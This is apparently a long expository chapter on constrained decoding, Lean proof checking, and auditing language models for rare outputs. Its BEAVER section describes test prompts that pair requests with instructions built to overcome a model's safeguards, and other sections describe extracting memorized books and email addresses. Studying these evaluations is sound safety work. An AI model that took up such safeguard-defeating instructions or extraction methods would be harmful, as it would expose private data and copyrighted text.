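Real tokens rarely match the symbols of a grammar neatly. A model may write "colorless" in two pieces, and a single token may contain both a quotation mark and a bracket. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with the operators "bvand", "bvor" and "bvlshr". When the model has written only the beginning of an operator, the parser has not yet received a complete symbol, so its state does not change, even though few operators are still possible. The software therefore has to work out separately which tokens could complete the symbol. Park,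 Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) report in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that this took earlier systems either more than a second per token or more than 30 minutes of preparation for each grammar. Their method made the preparation about 18 times faster.

### How masking distorts probabilities

A mask removes invalid strings, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the valid ones. Suppose a model starts with A (probability 0.9) or B (probability 0.1), and the only valid ending is x. The model writes x with probability 0.01 after A and 0.5 after B.

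| String | Model alone | With masking | Model's distribution restricted to valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.009 / 0.059 ≈ 0.15 |
| Bx | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85 |
| Anything else | 0.941 | 0 | 0 |

Both A and B can lead to a valid string, so the mask does not affect the first choice. After A, it removes the continuations that hold 99% of the probability and scales x from 1% up to 100%. The software cannot go back and choose B. Masking therefore yields Ax 90% of the time, although without the mask the model would produce Bx more than five times as often as Ax.

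Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to complete the string as 00000. With the grammar imposed, only 30% of outputs ended in 1.

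An auditor therefore has to treat the grammar as one of the sampling settings that determine what the model can produce. In the example, masking raised the probability of Ax a hundredfold. In the same way, a grammar that permits answers but has no rule for a refusal could turn a response that the model almost never gives into its usual one.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues' remedy is to aim for the last column of the table. If P is the model's distribution and L is the language of the grammar, a valid string w should have the probability

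Q(w) = P(w) / Σ P(v), summed over all v in L.

Software can sample from Q by letting the model write freely and discarding every invalid string. In the example, this takes about 17 attempts per valid string, and it may take far too many when outputs are long and the grammar is strict. To sample from Q token by token instead, the software must multiply each token's probability by c, the chance that the model, left alone, would complete a valid string after that token. Park and colleagues call c the expected future grammaticality. Here c is 0.01 after A and 0.5 after B, so the weights are 0.009 and 0.05, which give the right proportions.

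Computing c exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is infeasible for a neural network. The ASAp algorithm instead estimates c from the outputs sampled so far. It starts with c at 1 wherever a valid ending exists, which is the value masking implicitly uses throughout. Suppose the first output is Ax. The model gave 99% of the probability after A to invalid tokens, so ASAp lowers c after A to 0.01. For the next sample, the weights are 0.009 for A and 0.1 for B, which gives A a chance of only 8%. Once Bx has also been sampled, ASAp lowers c after B to 0.5, and the chance of A settles at the correct 15%.

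In practice, the correction can take thousands of outputs. Park and colleagues tested it on 36 problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, drawing 2,000 samples for each. On one problem about combining names, ASAp gave 1,588 correct programs and masking gave 12. On another, which required a program that turns "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F.", masking happened to favor the likeliest output and gave 363 correct programs, while ASAp had barely begun to converge and gave 69. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes such slow convergence to the number of invalid strings that ASAp has to discover, which can grow exponentially with the length of the output.

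Later methods try to avoid this drawback. *The Parser Already Knows* describes a small correction learned from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the model itself to fit the grammar. On one task, the trained model scored about 0.55 with a single output, while greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely permitted token, scored 0.34. The training improves outputs but changes the distribution that grammar-aligned decoding was meant to preserve, so an auditor would have to examine the trained model from scratch.

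### Correct answers in structured data

Many of the experiments use JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. A schema specifies which fields a JSON object must have and what type of value may go in each. Researchers disagree about whether enforcing a schema makes a model's answers worse.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that under certain conditions it cannot. If Z₁ … Zₙ are the totals by which the software divides at each step, masking changes the probability of a valid answer y from P(y) to

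P(y) / (Z₁ × … × Zₙ).

No total exceeds 1, so the probability of y cannot fall. The proof assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer and that the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask. A correct answer in the wrong format also counts as a failure in the proof.

This result is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues found. If Bx is the correct answer in the example above, masking doubles its probability from 5% to 10%, but discarding invalid strings and trying again would raise it to 85%. Masking is better than accepting whatever the model writes, but it can still be much worse than sampling from the right distribution.

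In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, masking generally helped when the conditions matched, and it helped most when the grammar included information about the answer. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, restricting the answer to exactly four letters ruled out many mistakes. Forcing a model to begin with "Let's think step by step" had mixed results and lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

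Asking for a format can also lower a model's accuracy, even when the format isn't enforced. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared ordinary prose answers with answers in four formats. The request for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model solve the problem in prose and convert the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average from the request alone, but masking still hurt one of them, GPT-5.4 nano. Its accuracy on mathematics in the XML format fell by 59 points with the mask and by 3 without it.

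Other tests also found that the effect varies widely between models. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing the grammar lowered scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, while asking for JSON made much less difference. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested models on data such as orders and invoices. Constraints raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75% but lowered that of the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35%. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. One likely reason for the large losses is that a schema can leave a model no room to reason before it answers, which breaks a condition of Nguyen and colleagues' proof. Average results are a poor guide to how a schema will affect a particular model, so it is worth testing the schema on the model that will use it.

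### Valid objects with wrong contents

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured form and content separately in three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. When the models were only asked for JSON, 61.5% of the outputs matched the schema, and enforcing the schema raised this to 100%. The share of correct answers, including those in malformed outputs, fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of correct answers in valid form hardly changed, going from 12.0% to 11.0%. But wrong answers in valid form, which a parser can't catch, rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of all outputs.

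In a second test, a model had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without enforcement, but 91.5% were correct without it and only 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

Masking alone can't explain this drop if the prompt and the grammar were the same in both conditions. A mask changes an output only when the model would otherwise have broken the grammar, and all 200 unmasked entries were valid. The enforced grammar may have been narrower than the check Ray applied afterwards, for example in the spacing or order of fields it allowed. If so, the model had to write in a slightly unfamiliar form, and the contents got worse as a result.

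### Types as a stricter grammar

Programming languages have rules beyond the order of symbols. A type system records what kind of value each expression has, such as a number or text, and which operations accept it. Type rules resemble the selectional rules that Chomsky added in 1965, under which "frighten" needs an animate object. For models that write code, type rules matter more than syntax. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on TypeScript, a typed language, and found that 94% of the errors that stopped programs from compiling were type errors.

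One parser also tracks types and searches for ways to complete an expression. In one program, a model had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. A syntactic grammar would let the model continue with `, 10)`. The type rules forbid this, but the search finds that adding `.toString()` would turn the number into text. The software draws a token and draws again if the parser rejects it, which avoids checking the whole vocabulary at every step. In a test with the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time.

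When the models wrote programs from a description, type constraints removed 75% of compilation errors on one benchmark and 56% on another. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, because a program can compile and still produce the wrong result. Mündler and colleagues applied the constraints only when an unconstrained program had failed to compile. This kept their parser, which did not cover all of TypeScript, from interfering with programs that were already valid.

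*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the constraints on throughout. The table compares the two studies on MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks. Each cell gives the result without constraints, then with them.

| Study | Model | Programs that compile | Programs that pass their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mündler and colleagues (only after a failure) | Gemma 2 2B | 83% → 93% | 40.4% → 42.4% |
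| Mündler and colleagues (only after a failure) | Qwen2.5 32B | 95% → 97% | 76.3% → 76.6% |
| Biagiola and colleagues (throughout, temperature 1) | Gemma 2 2B | 79% → 83% | 43.3% → 38.7% |
| Biagiola and colleagues (throughout, temperature 1) | Qwen2.5 32B | 95% → 92% | 78.5% → 72.2% |

The constraints did harm because they excluded some valid programs. The parser that enforced them would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. For instance, TypeScript lets a program call a function that it defines further down, but the parser did not. In one task, a model started to write a call to `isPalindrome`, which it would normally have defined later. Once it had written `is`, the parser forced it to complete the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The finished program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases,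 the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

Biagiola and colleagues then tested TOML, a much simpler language used for configuration files, and wrote a complete grammar for it. With that grammar, constrained decoding beat free decoding by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they removed features from the grammar, performance fell by as much as 97%. An auditor who finds a constrained model performing badly should therefore check whether the grammar excludes what the model was trying to write.

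### Proofs that a computer can check

Type rules can be strict enough to settle whether a mathematical proof is correct. In the programming language Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. If Lean accepts the expression, the statement is proved, and nobody has to follow the argument or trust the model that wrote it. This check comes closer to guaranteeing correct content than any other in this section, but it covers only the formal statement, which may not be what the author meant.

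Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates the gap between a well-formed statement and a correct one with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A plausible Lean version is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

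People would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the condition were n < 0 instead of n ≥ 3, the statement would be trivially true, because no natural number is below zero. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and only a reader who knew Fermat's theorem would notice the problem.

The statement can be hard to understand because its meaning depends on the definitions behind it. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. According to Xena, the existence of the proof is by far the best evidence that the statement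 is right. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. However, the proof would not rule out an error that made the theorem weaker.

A reader also has to confirm that the check took place. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists three conditions: the code compiles, compiling it includes the file with the main theorem, and the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Without the last condition, an author could add the theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it from itself. Compiling can take a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena reports that compiling it required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, an error that can let a checker accept a false proof.

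The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 show why the match between statements matters. About 45% came with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with such code and found that in about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and some files covered only intermediate results. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena calls that corollary an impressive result in its own right, but someone who heard only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily think Lean had checked the conjecture.

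## How can an auditor measure what a model can produce?

Enforcing a grammar restricts what a model can write, but most models write without one. An auditor then has to measure how likely a model is to produce a given kind of response. Running the model many times and counting such responses works for common ones but fails for rare ones. An auditor who can read the model's token probabilities can instead search through the possible responses in order of probability. The search does not depend on what the responses mean, but a person or a program still has to judge the responses it finds.

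### How many samples it takes

Suppose that a kind of response has probability p each time the model answers a prompt. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, an auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

runs. That is about 300 runs if p is 1%, and 3 million if p is one in a million. Seeing the response once also reveals little about how large p is. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, put the cost of a reliable estimate at about 100,000 runs when p is 0.1%.

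A test that finds no harmful responses is weak evidence that they are rare. If 1,000 runs contain none, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of a harmful response is below about 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 in a million runs. The test also cannot show that the probability is above zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the samples will almost always contain no instances of the output at either probability.

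Evaluations also typically use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of requests a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They try to forecast the worst prompts in a deployment from a small test by measuring the probability of the unwanted behavior for each test prompt and extrapolating from the ten highest values. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, they assume that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, −log p has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

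Jones and colleagues used only 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. These forecasts are informed estimates and can't guarantee a model's behavior, because the method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did and extrapolates from only ten values.

Jones and colleagues could measure such small probabilities because, in most of their experiments, they chose a specific text and computed its probability from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single run and no sampling. An auditor who doesn't know which text to look for also needs a way to find the texts that matter.

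### BEAVER's search

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches the possible responses to one prompt. Given a model and an oracle (a pass/fail test for responses), the program computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a response passes. Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds hold with certainty.

BEAVER builds a token tree. The root is the empty string, and each branch adds one token. A string's probability is again the product of its token probabilities. The ends of the branches form the frontier. Some of them are complete responses that the oracle has judged, and the rest are unresolved. The program repeats these steps:

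1. Take the most probable unresolved string.
2. If it is a complete response, have the oracle judge it.
3. If it is unfinished, run the model on it once and add a branch for each possible next token, including the end marker.
4. Update the bounds. Stop when no unresolved string has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when the budget of model runs is used up.

The bounds are

lower = total probability of the responses that passed,
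upper = 1 − total probability of the responses that failed.

An auditor computes the lower bound by counting everything unresolved as failing, and the upper bound by counting it as passing. The true probability lies between the two, so the auditor can stop at any time and still have a valid range.

Suppose that a model starts its response with the token a (probability 0.6) or b (0.3), or ends at once (0.1). After a, it ends with probability 0.8, and three other tokens share the rest equally. After b, it ends with probability 0.9, and one other token has the rest. The oracle passes the response "a" and the empty response, and fails "b". With a tolerance of 0.05, the search goes as follows:

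| String taken | Probability | What happens | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | 1 | Add a (0.6), b (0.3) and end (0.1) | 0 | 1 |
| a, unfinished | 0.6 | Add end (0.48) and three others (0.04 each) | 0 | 1 |
| a, complete | 0.48 | Passes | 0.48 | 1 |
| b, unfinished | 0.3 | Add end (0.27) and one other (0.03) | 0.48 | 1 |
| b, complete | 0.27 | Fails | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| empty response | 0.1 | Passes | 0.58 | 0.73 |

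The search stops after three model runs, with four strings unresolved. Their total probability is 0.15, so the bounds on the share of responses that pass are 15 percentage points apart, at 58% and 73%. The prompt is risky if the auditor requires 80% of responses to pass, safe if the auditor requires 50%, and open if the auditor requires 70%, because 70% lies between the bounds.

Some oracles can evaluate a response before it is finished. If "b" failed because it contained a forbidden word, every continuation of "b" would fail too. BEAVER could then subtract the whole 0.3 as soon as "b" appeared, which would lower the upper bound to 0.70 and avoid a model run.

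Taking the most probable string first keeps the number of strings to extend to a minimum. A string can never be more probable than its beginning, so any search that must judge every response with probability above ε has to extend every unfinished string above ε. Suresh and colleagues proved that BEAVER extends exactly those strings. When it finishes, it has therefore judged every response producible at threshold ε. If responses have at most L tokens, there are fewer than L/ε strings to extend. For L = 32 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 32,000 model runs, though the average in their tests was far lower.

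With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the tree would still grow too fast, so BEAVER discards very unlikely tokens at each step. It adds their probability to the upper bound, so both bounds stay valid, but it can miss some responses above ε. Other methods discard more. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) kept only a few of the most likely tokens at each step, so their guarantees apply to a truncated version of the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) also removes unlikely branches, but bounds the resulting error.

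### Privacy, insecure code and toxicity

Suresh and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to overcome the model's safeguards. They counted a prompt as risky if it was certain that the model would fail on it more than 10% of the time.

In the privacy task, the model saw five names with their email addresses and had to supply the address for a sixth name. A response failed if it contained any of 3,294 addresses from Enron company emails. In the code task, the model continued a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark had labeled insecure, and pattern-matching rules determined whether the result failed. In the toxicity task, the model continued a provocative sentence. The response failed if the classifier Detoxify gave any prefix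 of it a score of at least 0.5.

The table shows how many of the 300 prompts BEAVER certified as risky. The percentages are explained below.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 (45.2%) | 103 (29.0%) | 54 (13.8%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 (42.6%) | 117 (33.4%) | 281 (90.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 (48.2%) | 120 (34.4%) | 262 (83.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 (46.5%) | 97 (27.1%) | 93 (25.8%) |
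| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 (44.5%) | 155 (45.9%) | 279 (89.5%) |

The models differ most on toxicity, and a model's result on one task poorly predicts its result on another. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity but nearly as many risky prompts for code as Gemma-3-12B. The privacy results may overstate memorization, because the oracle checks only whether an address is on the list, and a model might sometimes guess an address from the name and the five examples.

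Suresh and colleagues built a sampling verifier to compare with BEAVER. It draws complete responses at random and adds the exact probability of each new one to the total for passing or failing responses. Its bounds are as certain as BEAVER's, but drawing the same response again doesn't tighten them. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the model runs. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods produced almost the same verdicts, though sampling took 13 times as many runs. The privacy responses were short and a few addresses had most of the probability, so random sampling soon produced them.

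Ordinary sampling could still detect much of the toxicity, despite the figure of 7.6. On average, Gemma-3-12B's responses to these prompts were toxic at least 68% of the time. A prompt with a 70% failure rate would fail about 14 times in 20 ordinary runs. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of that many failures would be about two in ten billion. The sampling verifier did badly because it had to establish its result with certainty and could count only the exact responses it had drawn, each of which might have a tiny probability. BEAVER could count all continuations of a toxic opening. An auditor who accepts statistical confidence can detect common failures with a few ordinary runs, without BEAVER.

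BEAVER is less suited to showing that failures are rare. When it stopped searching Qwen3-4B's code completions, the average gap between the bounds was about 25 percentage points. With bounds of 0.75 and 1, the model might never fail on a prompt, or it might fail up to a quarter of the time. Reducing the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap to 15 points but took more than five times as many model runs. These responses had at most 32 tokens, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows rapidly with length.

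*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure rare harm by searching only for harmful responses. The method averages a model's activations separately for harmful and harmless examples, much as Li and Kim did for grammar, and uses the difference between the averages to steer the search toward harmful text. It then adds up the probabilities that the model, without steering, assigns to the harmful responses it finds. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of harm, and poor steering makes this bound weaker but never wrong. The method can prove that a very unlikely harmful response is possible, but it can't show that a prompt is safe.

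Suresh and colleagues ran their own implementation of this method on 50 prompts per task, and it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did. For toxicity in Gemma-3-12B, for example, it certified 20 prompts and BEAVER certified 47. But the cutoff was again a failure rate of 10%, so we can learn little from the comparison about the very small probabilities that Nazeri and colleagues had in mind.

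### From one prompt to many

BEAVER's bounds apply to a single prompt. To extend them, Suresh and colleagues defined a population of prompts for each task. The toxicity population, for example, had 5,000 prompts, made by combining each of 50 requests with 100 sets of instructions. They drew their 300 prompts at random from this population and calculated a confidence interval for the share that BEAVER would certify as risky.

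The percentages in the table are the lower ends of these 95% confidence intervals. For every model, at least 42% of the privacy prompts, 27% of the code prompts and nearly 14% of the toxicity prompts in the population were risky. The uncertainty comes only from generalizing from 300 prompts to the whole population, since the verdict on each prompt is certain.

The certificates give only a lower bound on the true risk, because open prompts count as not risky and some of them may be risky. The true risk could therefore exceed the upper ends of the intervals. The certificates also apply only to the populations of prompts that the researchers built from templates. Ordinary users would send different prompts, and a determined attacker might find worse ones.

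### Searching for a pattern

An auditor can ask some questions about a model's output without an oracle that judges meaning. Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022), in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, used regular expressions, a notation for simple patterns in text. One short expression can stand for every date consisting of a month, a day and a year. If Lᵣ is the set of strings that match the expression and Lₘ is the set that the model can emit under given sampling settings, ReLM returns strings in

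Lᵣ ∩ Lₘ,

the strings that belong to both. With unrestricted sampling, Lₘ contains nearly everything, so the order of the results matters more than which strings are in the set. ReLM can search for the most probable matches first. *Replicating ReLM Results* (2025) explains that it does so with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network.

Kuchnik and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL to complete "George Washington was born on". With no restriction on the answer, the model gave a high probability to "this day in 1732", which is difficult to grade. A multiple-choice test would be easy to grade, but the result would depend on which wrong dates the tester included. Their tool, ReLM, in effect compared all possible dates. The most probable was July 4, 1732, followed by November 22, 1732, and then the correct date, February 22, 1732.

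To run such a query, ReLM must translate a character pattern into a token pattern. GPT-2 can encode even "The" in four ways: "The", "Th" + "e", "T" + "he", or "T" + "h" + "e". About 3% of the texts GPT-2 wrote without a prompt used a nonstandard encoding, so an auditor who counts only standard encodings will slightly underestimate what the model can produce.

Regular expressions are equivalent to the finite-state devices that Chomsky rejected as grammars of English, so they can't describe brackets nested to any depth. Kuchnik and colleagues also tested only GPT-2 models, which are very old. But ReLM shows how much an auditor can learn from form alone. It can find the date to which the model gives the highest probability without any information about what a date is, though an auditor needs a fact about Washington to find out that the date is wrong.

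### The probability of a known text

Audits of memorization start from a text the auditor already has, such as a passage from a book in the training data. The auditor computes the probability that the model, given the beginning of the passage, will produce the rest word for word. This takes one run because the model can calculate the probability of every token in a known text at once.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) turned this probability into a measure of risk: whether a passage would appear at least once in n attempts with probability p or more. The privacy-auditing toolkit *PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes the same measure. Older tests checked only the response a model gives when it always picks the most likely token, which can miss a passage that the model often reproduces. For example, Llama 1 13B continued a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*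 word for word with a probability of 14.3%, but its most-likely-token response differed slightly from the original.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied the method to 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. They counted a target as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, because the 50 tokens must have an average probability of about 87% each to meet it. Most models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the researchers could produce a nearly perfect copy from the book's first few words.

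An exact-match test is too narrow if a copy with a different dash or space also counts. With Llama 1's vocabulary, changing at most two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than 10¹² possibilities. In their work on near-verbatim text, Cooper and colleagues used beam search, which follows the 20 most probable partial responses at once, and added up the probabilities of the near copies it found. For the *Gatsby* sentence, versions within five token edits had a total probability of at least 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact text. This search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. It groups strings by counting edits, so it needs no judgment about meaning, but it would miss a paraphrase.

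A high probability does not by itself show that a model memorized a text, because the text may be predictable or the prompt may ask the model to repeat it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compared training texts with similar texts written after training had ended. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the passages in its training data. It did so for 1.8% of newer passages, which it could not have memorized. Predictability could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the newer passages almost never matched.

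The same comparison can reveal memorization that nobody would ever see in the output. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a later book by the same author. After they removed quotations from older works, no 50-token passage in the later books had a probability above 10⁻²¹, so higher values in the earlier books were evidence of memorization. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

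The 68.5% is relevant if an auditor wants to know whether the model contains a copy of the book, and the 12.3% is relevant if the auditor wants to know what users will see. Computing the probabilities required no interpretation of the text, but explaining them required a comparison that could not be made from the probabilities alone.

### What a verdict depends on

BEAVER nearly follows the order of work in Chomsky's scheme. In its basic form, it selects strings to extend based only on the model's probabilities, and the proof that this selection order is optimal holds for any oracle. An auditor could build the tree once for a prompt and later apply a different oracle to the same responses.

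The faster form has less of this independence because the oracle's verdicts on unfinished responses determine which branches BEAVER drops. In the toxicity test, the program ran Detoxify after every token, which took 73% of its running time. BEAVER had its largest advantage over sampling on this task, probably because it judged responses before they were complete.

The verdict always depends on the oracle, which in the toxicity test is Detoxify. In an earlier version of that test, raising Detoxify's cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201 out of 318. Both numbers are correct for the definition of toxicity that their cutoff sets. If Detoxify classifies an insult as non-toxic, BEAVER will add the insult's exact probability to the total for responses that pass.

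No perfect oracle exists for computer code. Suresh and colleagues note that semantic properties of code are undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can determine them correctly for every program. Suppose an oracle could always determine whether a program would ever delete a file. For any program Q that only does arithmetic, we could write a new program that runs Q and then deletes a file. The new program would delete a file if and only if Q eventually stops. The oracle could therefore determine whether Q stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

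People can still prove things about particular programs, as they do in Lean. But an oracle that has to give a result for any code a model writes must check a weaker property than the one the auditor cares about. It can run the code on a limited set of tests, or look for known dangerous patterns, as the rules in BEAVER's code task do. A program that contains none of those patterns may still be insecure in some other way.

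The sampling settings can change a verdict just as much. Suresh and colleagues normally used temperature 1 without discarding tokens. When they switched Qwen3-4B to always taking the most likely token, 163 of its 300 verdicts on code changed. Many open prompts became safe, since each prompt now had only one possible response, and the number of risky prompts fell from 103 to 85. Even repeating the test with the same settings changed three to six verdicts, because the software running the model did not return exactly the same probabilities each time.

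Such a guarantee therefore holds for one oracle, one prompt or population of prompts, one set of sampling settings and one version of the model's weights. Further training can change any probability, so the auditor has to repeat the search after each update. The search also requires the model's token probabilities. Developers can get these for their own models, and anyone can get them for open-weight models, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial model usually has to rely on samples.

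## Why can producing valid text be easier than checking that a generator stays valid?

BEAVER's search starts with an oracle, a test the auditor can use to check whether any response is valid. Often nobody can write such a test. For example, no program can decide whether an arbitrary English statement is true, though examples of true statements are easy to find. In learning theory, a program can learn to produce valid strings from examples alone under very weak assumptions, but an auditor with only examples often can't learn whether everything another program produces is valid.

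A generator can keep to strings that would be valid under any rules that fit the examples, while an auditor with only examples has to work out what counts as valid for every string the generator might produce. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, but a proof checker already has a test for correct proofs, which this auditor lacks.

### Identifying a language from examples

E. Mark Gold described the basic game in 1967. An opponent secretly picks a target language K from a possibly infinite list of candidates, each a set of strings. The opponent then reveals K's strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every string in K must eventually appear. After each example, the learner names a candidate. The learner identifies K in the limit if, from some point on, it always names K. It can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but nobody tells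 it whether its guesses are right.

All the examples are positive. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) compares this to children hearing many valid sentences and few invalid ones.

Numbers can stand in for strings. Let A be the set of all positive integers, and let Eₙ contain the numbers from 1 to n and all even numbers. For example, E₅ contains 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and so on. The candidates are A and every Eₙ.

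No learner can identify all of these languages. The opponent starts listing E₁ as 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Once the learner names E₁, the opponent shows 3 and continues with even numbers until the learner names E₃, then shows 5, and so on. If the learner never names the current language, the opponent keeps listing it and the learner fails on that language. Otherwise, every positive integer eventually appears, so the target is A, and the learner has named a wrong language infinitely often.

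In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which collections of languages a learner can identify. Every candidate needs a tell-tale, a finite set of its strings that no smaller candidate inside it also contains. The largest odd number in Eₙ is a tell-tale for Eₙ. A has none, because any finite set of numbers also fits inside some Eₙ. Without A on the list, the learner could succeed by always naming Eₙ for the largest odd n it had seen, so adding that one broad candidate makes the problem impossible. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) adds that the learner also needs a way to obtain the tell-tales. Few collections meet these conditions, and even the languages of finite-state devices, which Chomsky thought too simple for English, do not.

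### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, changed the goal of the game. The learner now prints a string after each example, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every string it prints is in K and has not yet appeared among the examples. With the candidates above, the learner can easily succeed by printing even numbers that the opponent has not shown. These are valid for every candidate, so the learner never needs to identify the target.

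Other collections have no such safe strings. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, each candidate is an evenly spaced sequence of integers, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, plus a finite set of other integers. The examples so far might all come from the finite set, so the learner can't be certain of any further number. It can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers it has seen and adding their difference to the larger one. Once the opponent has used up the finite set and shown enough of the sequence, this method always gives a valid number, but the learner never knows when that point has come.

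Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages. A collection is countable if one can number its languages 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any collection in which every language has a finite written description, such as a grammar, is countable.

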